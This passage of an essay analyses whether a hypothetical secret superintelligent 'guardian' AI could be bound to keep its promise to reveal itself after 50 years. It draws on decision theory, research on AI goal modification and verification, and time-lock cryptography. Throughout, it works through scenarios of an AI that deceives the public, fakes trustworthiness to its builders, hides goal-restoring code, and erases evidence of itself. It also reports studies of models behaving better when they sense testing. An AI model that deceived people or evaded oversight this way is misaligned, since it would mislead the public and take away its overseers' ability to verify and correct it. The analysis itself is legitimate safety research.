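Parents who conceive with donated sperm or eggs may resemble a benevolent guardian more closely than governments do, since governments have enemies and elections to worry about. Those who keep this secret from their child usually do so out of concern for the child or for each other. A parent might plan to explain when the child is old enough. Like "when humanity is ready", that plan has no date, and the parent both judges the child's readiness and influences it. The child may seem too young to understand at five, and too likely to take it badly at thirteen. The child can't object to the delay without already knowing there is something to tell.

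So a parent's sincere intention to tell is weak evidence that the child will find out from them. But the child could also find out from a grandmother who knows or a cousin's DNA test. A parent who realizes this has a reason to speak first, and that reason gets stronger as the child grows up. The guardian has no relatives who might reveal its secret, and it may be able to prevent the equivalent of a DNA test.

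Psychologists who deceive people in experiments work under much tighter conditions. They normally have to debrief participants afterwards, explaining what the deception was and why they used it. An ethics board reviews the plan before the experiment starts. The board therefore knows about the deception while it is going on, knows when the explanation is due, and can refuse permission if the plan for explaining it is inadequate. The participants also agreed to take part in a study, even if the researcher misled them about its purpose.

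The team in the running case could appoint a similar board, whose members would know the date and could examine the promise before the launch. But an ethics board has power over a researcher because it can stop the study and the researcher's employer will back the board. After the launch, the guardian's board could do no more than the team could.

### How far a guardian resembles these keepers

The seven-year delay in the Kennedy case is a poor basis for predicting how long a guardian would delay. Some of the differences between the agencies and a guardian suggest that a guardian would do better. Agencies have reputations to protect, and *House Task Force Asks Congress to Rebuke the CIA* (tuzarapost, 2026) reports that the task force accused three senior CIA officials of giving investigators "false or misleading accounts". If the CIA was partly hiding its own failures, we can infer little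 from its behaviour about a guardian that cares only about human good and feels no embarrassment. A superintelligence also wouldn't need years to review 16,000 records or lose time to a pandemic.

Other reasons for delay would still apply if the keeper were a superintelligent guardian. The fear of irreversible harm in 2017 had nothing to do with slow paperwork, and a guardian could feel it just as strongly. The guardian would also have far more to disclose than any agency, so it could find more things that might go wrong.

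The human keepers faced public pressure that a guardian nobody knows about would not face. The Assassination Records Review Board's *The Problem of Secrecy and the Solution of the JFK Act* explains that 30 years of secrecy had led Americans to believe that their government had something to hide. Congress presented the 1992 Act as a solution to that suspicion. Each later postponement required a public certification, so journalists and researchers could count the delays and complain about them.

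The Kennedy records also had a custodian separate from the people who decided whether to release them. The Act prohibited agencies from destroying or altering the files and required them to send copies to the National Archives. The Archives has no authority to declassify anything, as its *JFK Assassination Records* points out, so it could not end the delay, but it could keep the files intact until a President was willing to release them. A guardian would fill the roles of archive, agency and President, and if it postponed disclosure for long enough, it could also decide which records still existed when it disclosed them.

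## Binding the guardian through its own values and decision rule

The agencies that held the Kennedy files had fixed interests, which outsiders could oppose but not change. The team can choose a guardian's values before the launch, and the guardian may later be able to change them. With suitable values or a suitable decision rule, it might reveal itself in year 50 even if hiding looked slightly better by then.

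### Promises from an agent that always does what is best

Doing whatever is best at the time sounds like a good rule for a guardian, but it may make promises worthless. D. H. Hodgson argued this in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). His target was act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. He imagined a society of perfect act-utilitarians who all know this about one another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15: Singer, "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?"* sets out his argument roughly as follows:

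1. Promises are useful because people expect others to keep them and can plan on that basis.
2. A perfect act-utilitarian keeps a promise only if keeping it has the best consequences.
3. Keeping it has the best consequences only if the other person expects it.
4. So he will keep it only if he believes that she expects it, and she will expect it only if she believes that he believes this.
5. Neither has any reason to form the first belief, so the promise changes nothing.

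Suppose two act-utilitarians agree to play tennis at noon. Each should go only if the other is going, and the agreement gives neither any evidence that the other will go. Hodgson concluded that people would probably do better to follow more specific moral rules, even if they never made a mistake in applying act-utilitarianism. The handout notes that this wouldn't obviously show that act-utilitarianism is false. It might only show that people shouldn't always live by it.

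David Lewis replied in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson wrongly assumes that his utilitarians can reason only from the facts he has stipulated. The tennis players might also know, for example, that people in their town usually turn up when they have said they will, and that could be enough for both to go to the court. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects to replies of this kind on the grounds that people can have such expectations only if they already keep agreements, and Hodgson was asking how perfect act-utilitarians could begin to.

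Even if Lewis is right about tennis, his reply does little for the guardian. The tennis players want the same thing, and both turning up and both staying at home are stable outcomes, so a small piece of extra knowledge can lead them to the better one. In the launch game, hiding is worth 110 to the guardian and disclosure 100, and the team's expectations no longer affect those payoffs once it has launched, so extra knowledge gives the guardian no reason to disclose.

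Lewis's point helps the team in a different way. They built the guardian, so they know more about it than just that it does what is best. If they know it counts breaking its word as a loss of more than 10, they can rely on the promise. But then the guardian isn't the pure act-utilitarian Hodgson described.

In the abstract of his 1973 paper, on PhilArchive, J. L. Mackie accepted that promising would have "only a limited role" in a society of Hodgson's utilitarians, because its normal function is to help people with different purposes to compromise. Utilitarians who all want the same thing have less need of it. The team and the guardian don't want quite the same thing, so they need promises to help them compromise.

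Peter Singer suggested treating a promise as an honest forecast. "I promise to reveal myself" would then mean that the guardian now thinks disclosure will be best and expects to act accordingly. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, such a promise is less useful than an ordinary one because the listener learns only what the speaker currently thinks best. A guardian that had worked through the launch game would have to forecast that it would hide.

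Singer also argued that promising is a valuable practice, which gives act-utilitarians a reason to support it by keeping their word. But according to the handout, this reason is weak because one broken promise does very little damage to the practice. A breach that nobody discovers would do no damage.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, answers a related argument of Hodgson's about threats. Rex is an act-utilitarian dictator who punishes people only to deter later crimes, and everybody knows how many occasions for crime there will be. Rex won't punish a crime on the last occasion, because there are no later crimes to deter. Everyone knows this, so punishing on the second-last occasion can't make anyone expect punishment on the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier occasion. Regan replies that the argument assumes Rex's actions can't change what people expect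 of him. If he punishes someone, people may start to expect more punishment, which gives him a reason to punish.

This reply doesn't solve the problem of the last occasion, and the guardian has only one occasion. The team might try to create more by asking it to keep smaller promises before the launch. An act-utilitarian guardian would keep all of them, because a good record makes a launch more likely. That record would therefore give the team little evidence about whether the guardian would keep the one promise that falls due after it has got what it wanted.

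The handout describes a way out. An act-utilitarian can have good reason to acquire a disposition that will sometimes lead her to do less good than she could. A parent who loves her children will occasionally favour them when she could have helped a stranger more, but it is still better that parents love their children. By the same reasoning, a guardian could have good reason in year 0 to become an agent that keeps its promises even when breaking them would do somewhat more good.

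### The hitchhiker and the toxin

Derek Parfit devised a case that shows what an agent can gain from such a disposition. A man is stranded in a desert without any money. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her when they arrive. He cares only about himself, and she can always tell when somebody is lying. He knows that once he is in town he will have no reason to pay, so he can't honestly say that he will, and she leaves him there. If he had been disposed to pay, he would have lost a little money but survived.

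The team are like the driver, since they must act first and can refuse. The launch corresponds to the lift, and disclosure corresponds to the payment.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why the guardian can't get this disposition simply by noticing that it would be useful. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink the toxin.

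Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

The guardian has the same problem if it cares only about future consequences. The prospect of being launched gives it a good reason to intend disclosure, but that reason is gone once it has been launched and the time comes to disclose.

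### Three proposals for following through

David Gauthier argued that people should judge dispositions first and acts second. His "constrained maximiser" keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who would do the same, even when he would gain by breaking one. Parfit (2001) explains the reasoning in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* before attacking it. If we always did what was best for ourselves, we would break promises whenever we gained by it, and people who knew this would refuse to make agreements with us. It would be better still to look trustworthy and cheat, but Gauthier thinks we are too "translucent" to hide our real intentions every time. Being trustworthy is therefore better for us, and Gauthier thinks it is rational to act on a disposition that is good for us to have.

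Gauthier is writing about self-interest, but we can replace the agent's own benefit with the guardian's estimate of human good. Parfit points out that the view then depends on *when* the disposition has to be beneficial. He distinguishes three versions, which have different implications for the guardian:

- It is enough that the guardian reasonably expected the disposition to do good when it acquired it. The guardian should then disclose.
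- Acquiring the disposition must actually have done good on balance. The guardian should still disclose, because otherwise the team would not have launched it.
- The disposition must still be doing good when the guardian acts on it. The guardian should then hide, because the launch is over and the disposition now costs it 10.

Parfit uses a desert-island case to push Gauthier toward the third version. You threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I have acquired a disposition to ignore threats, which once saved my life. On the second version, I ought to refuse and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit thinks I should try to lose the disposition and would be irrational to keep it if I could lose it. The third version avoids this result, but it doesn't support keeping a promise that one could break quickly and in secret.

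A guardian that keeps its promise gives up 10 points and survives, so its case is much less extreme than the coconut example. Parfit grants that Gauthier's view has some appeal for promises. He also agrees that an agent should *acquire* useful dispositions if it can, and denies only that acting on them has to be rational. The team wouldn't need to settle that dispute if the guardian had no way to lose the disposition. But a guardian that agreed with Parfit and could remove its own trustworthiness in year 50 would do so.

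Strotz's remedy is to settle for the best plan that one will actually follow, which leaves the guardian with 0 in the launch game. Under Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", an agent instead adopts the best plan overall and later sticks to it because it is the plan, unless something has happened that the plan didn't allow for. In year 50, such a guardian would ask whether it had learned anything that would have changed the plan in year 0, rather than compare 110 with 100 again.

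A defender of resoluteness can say that the guardian of year 50 benefits from it too. If the team had expected the guardian to reconsider, they would never have launched it, and it would have 0 instead of 100. The critic replies that they did launch it, and that it can now get 110 by reconsidering. This is the toxin puzzle again, and resolute choice answers it only by letting an agent count an earlier plan as a reason in itself.

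Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, avoids the comparison. An ordinary agent chooses what is best given everything it now knows. An updateless agent instead follows the *policy* that would have scored best from its starting point, before it took into account which situation it is in. A policy specifies what to do in every situation the agent might face. If the team can read the guardian's policy perfectly, "disclose in year 50" scores 100 because the team launches, while "hide in year 50" scores 0 because it doesn't. The guardian therefore discloses, although it knows by then that the launch has already happened. An updateless hitchhiker pays the driver for the same reason.

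A policy can also contain exceptions. It might score higher than a plain promise if the team would have accepted its exceptions, but it scores 0 if they would have made the team refuse to launch. An updateless guardian would therefore apply the earlier test for excuses to itself.

The weak point is that the guardian scores policies using the beliefs it started with. If it started with a mistaken estimate of how well the team could read it, it might permanently follow the wrong policy.

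### The team have to be able to predict the guardian

All three proposals give the guardian a reason to disclose only if its later conduct affected someone's earlier choice, which requires someone who could predict that conduct. Suppose the team examines the guardian before the launch to predict whether it will disclose. Suppose also that the prediction is right with probability *q* whether the guardian will disclose or hide, and that the team launches only if it predicts disclosure. A guardian that will disclose then gets 100*q* on average, and one that will hide gets 110(1 − *q*).

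| Accuracy of the team's reading | A guardian that will disclose | A guardian that will hide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 60% | 60 | 44 |
| 75% | 75 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 11 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

If the team's accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, the guardian's best policy is to promise disclosure and then hide. A constrained maximiser would have no reason to be trustworthy, and a resolute chooser would plan to deceive and stick to the plan. Keeping the promise becomes as good for the guardian as breaking it at an accuracy of about 52%, so the team need only do slightly better than chance. This threshold is low because the guardian gains only 10 by hiding. If it gained 1,000, the team would need an accuracy of about 91%.

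They would also have to act on what they find. A team that initially puts the chance of disclosure at 50%, and rates permanent hiding at −20, should launch if that chance is above 25%. A bad reading from a test with 60% accuracy lowers the chance only to 40%, so the team would launch anyway. The guardian could foresee this, so the test would give it no reason to disclose. A bad reading should stop the launch only if the test is more than 75% accurate.

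A superintelligence is likely to be far less translucent than Gauthier's people, who reveal their dispositions in conversation. It controls what it shows, and it can predict the team much better than they can predict it. The team's main advantage is being able to examine it before launch, perhaps while it is less capable.

Nobody else is in even that position. The public in the running case never considered whether to launch a guardian, so none of the three proposals gives the guardian a reason to disclose for the public's sake. Nor do they give it a reason to keep a solitary vow, whether or not it could release itself from one. A confidant recruited in year 20 might give it a reason if he would expose the guardian unless he expected it to disclose, but he would need to be good at predicting it, and other people would need to believe him.

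### Building disclosure into its goals

A guardian that wanted to reveal itself would not need an unusual decision rule. The team could try to build it to value an informed public for its own sake, or the guardian could change its own goals to get itself launched.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI could gain from changing its own utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well, but Alice, like the team in the launch game, sees that it will have no reason to keep its word afterwards. If the AI visibly alters its utility function so that breaking its word counts as a serious loss, Alice can believe the promise, and the AI ends up better off even by its original utility function.

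In the launch game, the guardian could give itself a penalty of 30 for staying hidden after year 50. It would then value hiding at 80 and disclosure at 100. By its original values, it gets 100 from making this change and 0 from refusing, so it should make the change in year 0. Unlike a sacrifice before the launch, which a dishonest guardian would also make, this change removes the preference for hiding.

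Miller and colleagues list three conditions that hold in most cases where an AI would change its own goals. The AI expects the change to serve its original goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. The second condition fails soon after the launch. They think an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its goals unchanged. The team therefore needs the guardian to change its goals before the launch, while it still depends on them.

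A guardian that could visibly bind itself but declined would also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues imagine a similar choice before a first date, when you could cast a spell, at some sacrifice, that everyone would recognise as forcing you to tell the truth. If you could cast it and didn't, your date would trust you less than if no such spell existed.

### An agent that can change its goals can change them again

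Although the guardian could remove the penalty in year 49, it would have little reason to, because an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has at the time. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It keeps its current goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Likewise, removing the penalty and then hiding would still score 80 by the altered guardian's present measure, so it leaves the penalty in place.

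This works only if the penalty depends on people actually remaining ignorant. Suppose the engineers had instead made the guardian want only to avoid an internal signal, something like guilt, that fires when it breaks a promise. It could then switch the signal off, stay hidden and collect the full 110.

A guardian might also have arranged to return to its old goals later. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could really change its goals but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old ones. The changed AI would not want this to happen. In the story that opens their paper, the AI searches itself for such a virus but can't rule one out, because its earlier self might have given it false memories. Such a guardian would be sincere in year 0, so even a perfect test of sincerity would miss the danger.

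Goals can also drift through a series of acceptable steps. In another of their examples, an AI that loves paperclips and an AI that loves thumbtacks ally, and each adopts both goals equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared measure the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI now hates what it originally wanted. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could accept a new goal only if all its past goals would favour the change. The guardian has no rivals to threaten it, but the same rule would protect disclosure from gradual revisions made for other reasons.

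The power to change goals also makes exposure less of a deterrent. Miller and colleagues note that an AI that has publicly broken a promise can win back trust by altering itself again, so it has less to fear from a bad reputation. A guardian exposed in year 60 could offer to do this.

### A fixed goal may describe disclosure badly

The opposite danger is that the guardian never changes its goal and the goal is wrong. If the team ask it to make everyone *believe* that a guardian exists, it could do so by persuasion or by tampering with people's brains, without giving them anything to check. If they ask it to publish its complete record, it could release more pages than anyone could read in a lifetime. In either case, the guardian might be doing exactly what it valued, so it would have no motive to look for what the team had meant.

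The size of the penalty also matters. A penalty of 30 is enough when hiding is only 10 points better, but not if the guardian comes to see hiding as 50 points better, which it might. A much larger penalty guards against that, but it could also make the guardian disclose when disclosure is disastrous. If disclosure in year 50 would cause a catastrophe that made the outcome 1,000 points worse, a guardian with a penalty of 2,000 for silence would disclose anyway.

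Giving the guardian a general love of honesty and letting it work out the details may leave it unable to keep secrets, because others can draw conclusions from its silence. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, defended by an AI that cannot lie. If the castle is strong, the AI says so and the attacker leaves. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness and destroys the castle.

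A thoroughly honest guardian would have similar trouble hiding. If someone asked a computer it was running whether the guardian existed, it couldn't say no, and refusing to answer might give it away. So the team need a guardian that will deceive billions of people for 50 years and still keep its word to a dozen engineers. Human spies sometimes manage something like this, but the team would be trying to verify the honesty of a system they had designed to deceive.

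### Being bound and being seen to be bound

If a guardian has made itself trustworthy but can't show it, the team refuse to launch and both sides get 0. If it only looks trustworthy, they launch it and it hides. As Miller and colleagues and Parfit recognise, an agent gains most when others believe it has bound itself but it hasn't. The team should therefore expect a guardian to work hard to look trustworthy, whatever its goals are.

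The public, by contrast, took no part in the decision to launch, so evidence about the guardian's goals in year 0 doesn't help them. They only need the guardian to have those goals in year 50.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read, or submit to a program that would inspect the code and report only its goals. Patell and Guest show that a sceptical observer would have to check much more. A rival of the United States would need to verify both that the AI systems it knew about would not help to threaten it and that there were no powerful systems it didn't know about. Similarly, the team would need to know that the guardian they had examined would reveal itself and that it had no hidden copy with different goals.

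They would also need to know that the guardian's goals stayed the same after the inspection. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. The guardian would presumably have access to its own weights, and after the launch anyone else could inspect them only with its permission or with the help of some outside device.

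Research on current models suggests that developers can't yet verify lasting dispositions. In February 2026, Patell and Guest called the relevant technologies "relatively nascent". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Also in 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation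 is real. A guardian would be much more capable than these models, and in year 50 it would be in a real situation, not a test.

### Passing the promise to a successor

Even if the team could verify the guardian's goals perfectly, a different system might be in charge by year 50. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for AI systems that help develop later ones. One solution is for each system to refuse to help build the next unless the next carries the same guarantee, including the refusal. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers can't yet steer a single system reliably, let alone a long series of them.

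Even small errors become serious when the guardian replaces itself many times. If it did so once a month, there would be 600 replacements by year 50. Assuming that failures are independent, the promise would have a 90% chance of surviving all of them only if each replacement had at most about a 1 in 5,700 chance of losing it. A team content with a 25% chance could accept a risk of about 1 in 430 per replacement. A stored record of the guardian's original aims would help, as long as each system interpreted it the same way.

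Patell and Guest also warn that success could be dangerous. Many researchers think people need to be able to change an AI's goals to correct accidents, and a guarantee that survives every generation would suppress that ability by design. If the team had described disclosure badly, the mistake would survive too. People could also use the same technique to lock in malicious principles.

The wording of the guardian's goal would determine whether it cared what its successors did. A guardian that only wanted to avoid breaking its own promise could build a successor in year 49 and shut itself down. The successor, having promised nothing, could stay hidden without breaking a promise. A guardian that wanted people to know the truth would reject this plan as another way of keeping them ignorant. An updateless guardian should reject it too, since a team that foresaw the plan would not have launched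 the guardian. But neither of these two guardians could safely leave the disclosure to a successor, because each system in the line might leave it to the next indefinitely, as in the procrastination paradox.

The promise must also bind systems that have no goals. Patell and Guest point out that people could keep using technologies an AI had invented after they no longer needed the AI. A guardian might likewise leave behind a simple program that deleted evidence of the guardian's existence wherever it appeared. That program could keep hiding the guardian's past after every system that inherited the promise had stopped running.

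## Binding the guardian through devices it cannot undo

A guardian could also leave behind a program that publishes the evidence of its past at the end of year 50. If the guardian can still switch the program off in year 49, the program doesn't bind it. If it can't, the program constrains the guardian, so a working device would replace the unenforceable promise with an enforceable one.

In year 0, both sides should want to bind the guardian with devices it cannot undo, because the guardian still needs the team to believe it. After the launch, it loses this reason to bind itself, so the team needs the devices in place beforehand.

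### Whether the strongest agent can limit itself

An agent stronger than everyone else might seem unable to make anything that could hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the best-known version of this puzzle, which is whether an omnipotent being could create a stone too heavy for it to lift. In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), Mackie asks more generally whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot afterwards control, or rules that then bind it. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it has made them, and if it can't, there is already something it cannot do.

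Mackie sees the same paradox in law. Could the British parliament forbid all future parliaments to nationalise the banks or to repeal that ban? He separates the power to make ordinary laws from the power to make laws about what the legislature may do. A parliament with the second power can use it to take the first away from later parliaments, so no institution can have both powers without limit for ever.

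Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* explains that Hart drew a similar distinction. A sovereign with "continuing" omnipotence has unlimited power at every moment, so it can never limit itself irrevocably, whereas one with "self-embracing" omnipotence can do so, after which it is no longer omnipotent. The usual British doctrine is of the continuing kind. Ekins's *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* summarises it as the freedom to enact any law except one that binds later parliaments. However, according to a note in *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), the jurist A. V. Dicey thought Parliament could abdicate if it did so completely.

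Mackie's paradox doesn't arise here because the guardian is very powerful but not omnipotent. Mackie remarks that a human mechanic can make a machine he cannot control, and the team did this when they launched the guardian. The point about time still applies. "Stronger than all governments combined" describes the guardian at one moment. It doesn't follow that the guardian must stay that strong, or that it couldn't use its strength to make itself weaker.

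Suber doubts that Hart and Mackie have solved the legal paradox, partly because a law that one generation regards as unchangeable lasts only as long as later generations accept it. A guardian that binds itself only through its own goals or rules has a similar problem, because the guardian of year 50 must still accept them. A device should work even if the guardian no longer accepts those goals or rules.

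The device also has to bind a guardian that has had 50 years to grow. A guardian that can't undo the device today may be able to later. To give up a power for good, it would also have to give up the means of getting that power back, which would be hard for a superintelligence that keeps inventing things.

### A device that might fail can still bind

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the guardian could probably defeat the device but isn't sure. Suppose that staying hidden is worth 110 to it and disclosure 100, as before, and being exposed against its will only 60, because people would trust it less. If the device has a probability *s* of exposing it, trying to hide is worth 110(1 − *s*) + 60*s*, or 110 − 50*s*, so the guardian should disclose whenever *s* is above 20%.

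So a device that fails three times out of four could still be enough. But if exposure were worth 90 to the guardian, the device would have to succeed more than half the time. These values are invented, but they give the team an easier target than a perfect lock.

### Costs that change the choice and costs that don't

Patell and Guest sort ways of making a commitment credible into four kinds of costly signal and one kind of guarantee. They are writing about states, but the examples in this table apply their categories to the guardian.

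| Class | When the guardian pays | Does the cost depend on what it does? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Giving away an invention before the launch |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Providing an expensive service every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a possible refund | Yes, it gets the refund only if it keeps its word | A deposit |
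| Foreclosure guarantee | Nothing, but it loses an option | The option is gone whatever it wants | Losing the ability to hide |

Sunk and instalment costs don't help, because they don't change the guardian's final choice. Suppose it gives up 30 before the launch and 1 a year for the next 50 years, 80 in total. In year 50, disclosure leaves it with 20 and hiding leaves it with 30, so hiding is still better by 10. As with any sacrifice before the launch, a dishonest guardian would make these sacrifices as readily as an honest one.

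*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states the rule that an action can prove something about an agent only if faking it would leave the agent worse off. In an ordinary crisis, mobilising troops can pass this test, because a state that doesn't want to fight has little reason to prepare for a risky war. Patell and Guest argue that overwhelming power removes the risk. An unrivalled state could exploit its position while losing almost nothing, so giving something up to send a signal doesn't show that it is restrained.

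Tying hands works differently in Patell and Guest's model, where the state sends its rival a signal before the rival decides whether to attack. If the signal commits an aggressive state to a penalty at least as large as its gain from exploiting its power, even that state holds back, and the rival has no reason to attack.

Restrained and aggressive states send the same signal in this model, so the rival never finds out which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. For the same reason, a penalty of more than 10 for hiding would let the team launch the guardian without knowing its intentions, provided the penalty is still large enough in year 50 despite the power shift.

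In the model, a signal can separate the two kinds of state if the aggressive kind would rather fight early than give up the chance to dominate. Similarly, a guardian that considers disclosure worse than never being launched would refuse a binding device, and the team would know from the refusal not to launch it.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes a method that seems less demanding, but it requires a commitment that the guardian doesn't have. A state that has committed itself in advance to a rule about when to send a signal needs to give up very little for the signal to be informative. Laws or automated algorithms could supply that commitment. But if the team had an algorithm that the guardian couldn't alter, they could have it publish the evidence.

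### Deposits and automatic penalties

Escrow is Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost. An independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. Patell and Guest describe three difficulties with escrow, the first of which is easier to deal with in the case of disclosure than it is for states.

The holder has to decide when to return the deposit. A state that promises restraint has to stay restrained indefinitely, but once its deposit was returned, it could attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that such a state might instead keep computer chips abroad, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Disclosure is a single event, so the holder could return a guardian's deposit a year or two later, once it was clear that people still remembered what they had learned.

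The parties must also agree on a deposit large enough to be worth more than 10 to the guardian in year 50, when its wealth may have grown enormously. Patell and Guest suggest using things that AI won't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or making the deposit grow over time. But a guardian that cares only about human good would have little reason to mind losing a painting. It would mind losing the machines it uses to prevent wars and epidemics, but then people would bear part of the penalty.

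Finally, a dominant state could take its deposit back by force. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the holder destroy the deposit as soon as it notices a breach. An attack on another country is hard to miss, but the guardian would break its promise by doing nothing. To notice this, the holder would have to know the promised date, and therefore the secret. No holder in the running case could keep anything from the guardian by strength alone, so the arrangement would depend on how quickly the holder could destroy the deposit.

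Automatic degradation replaces the holder with a mechanism. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects that their owner has launched a first strike. They find a precedent in the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. If a party reported a serious failure to comply, sanctions returned after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

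A timed mechanism suits a promise of disclosure well, because the guardian would break that promise by staying silent. The mechanism should impose the penalty at the deadline unless it has received proof that the guardian has revealed itself. A US rule similarly opens old records when officials do nothing.

But the mechanism has to detect disclosure. Patell and Guest point out that it is much easier to build a weapon that can detect its own location than one that can determine who started a war. Similarly, a device can track the date far more easily than it can determine whether people have received a complete account in a form they can check. A mistake could cut off a guardian that has kept its word, perhaps during an emergency.

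The penalty would also apply only to machines connected to the mechanism. Patell and Guest note that a state could build new systems outside such a scheme, though the expense would discourage it somewhat. The team could inspect everything in year 0, but for the next 50 years probably only the guardian could maintain the mechanism or check that it still worked.

### Sealing the evidence for 50 years

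The guardian could instead hand over the evidence in year 0, in a form that nobody can read until year 50. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to "send information into the future", for example to keep a diary unreadable for fifty years.

"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" describes how to encrypt a message with a key and hide the key behind a calculation with a chosen number of steps. Sharing the work among many computers speeds up most large calculations, but apparently not this one, because each step needs the result of the step before. The paper compares this to pregnancy, since two women can't have a baby in four and a half months.

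The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver squares a starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats the process with that remainder. With the tiny primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. Starting from 2, the results are 4, 16, 25 (the remainder when 256 is divided by 77), 9, 4 and so on. After ten squarings, the result is 16.

The maker can get there much faster. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Knowing the primes lets the maker replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the solver can't find them in any reasonable time and has to do all the squarings. Rivest and colleagues know of no other obvious shortcut, but they don't prove that none exists.

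A computer doing 10 million squarings a second would do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in 50 years, so the team could set a puzzle of that length. But a machine ten times faster would solve it in 5 years. The team therefore has to predict how fast computers will become.

Rivest tried to do this in 1999. The Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was sealing a time capsule and wanted a puzzle, later known as LCS35, that would take about 35 years to solve. Rivest explains how he chose its length in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second, and expected speeds to rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold after that. These figures gave a total of about 80 trillion squarings.

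Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, was the first to solve the puzzle, in 2019, 20 years after its release. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he spent about three and a half years on it with an ordinary computer processor. A second team used specialised hardware and took two months. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, dates the second team's solution to 10 May, less than four weeks after Fabrot's. That team must have computed about 15 million squarings a second, while Rivest's forecast implied fewer than 200,000 even at the end of the 35 years.

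A similar error would end the guardian's secrecy decades early. But the guardian may influence how fast computers improve, so it could make the team's forecast more accurate than Rivest's. The timing would then partly depend on the guardian.

### Who would open it

A time-lock puzzle opens only if someone works on it. Rivest and colleagues warn that a ten-year puzzle started five years late will be finished five years late, apart from any time saved by faster machines. Fabrot began working on LCS35 more than 16 years after MIT published it. Rivest says he had no idea that anyone was working on it, and Wired's headline, *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, is fair. A writer for ScienceBlogs (2019) recalls that in 2017 he knew of nobody trying to solve it and expected the answer to come from the official announcement planned for 2033.

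The guardian's puzzle would have no official announcement as a backup, and the team couldn't tell people why they should solve it without giving away the secret. They could attach it to a time capsule, as MIT did, and hope that somebody tried it out of curiosity. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes an alternative by Jager that nobody has to work on deliberately. It uses the Bitcoin network as a clock, so the calculations people already do for other reasons eventually make the message readable, though somebody would still have to notice and read it.

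The puzzle only stops people from reading the evidence early. The guardian is bound because other people hold copies it can't recall. A single copy in a vault that the guardian controls would not bind it. Once thousands of people have copies, the guardian no longer controls the evidence, although it might still be able to intercept the result. Fabrot sent his answer to a single laboratory, and a guardian that had changed its mind could learn of such a message before the public did. Several independent solvers would make interception harder, and under the earlier assumptions the team need only a 20% chance that one of them gets the result to the public.

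Rivest and colleagues add that outsiders can't tell whether a locked message contains anything meaningful. The team should therefore write or check the message before sealing it, since they could otherwise wait 50 years only to find that the guardian had locked up nonsense. Even an honest message could describe only the guardian's existence and original design, not what it did after the message was sealed. The guardian could seal a new report each year to open in year 50, locking the year 10 report for 40 years, for example, but it would have to remain willing to do so.

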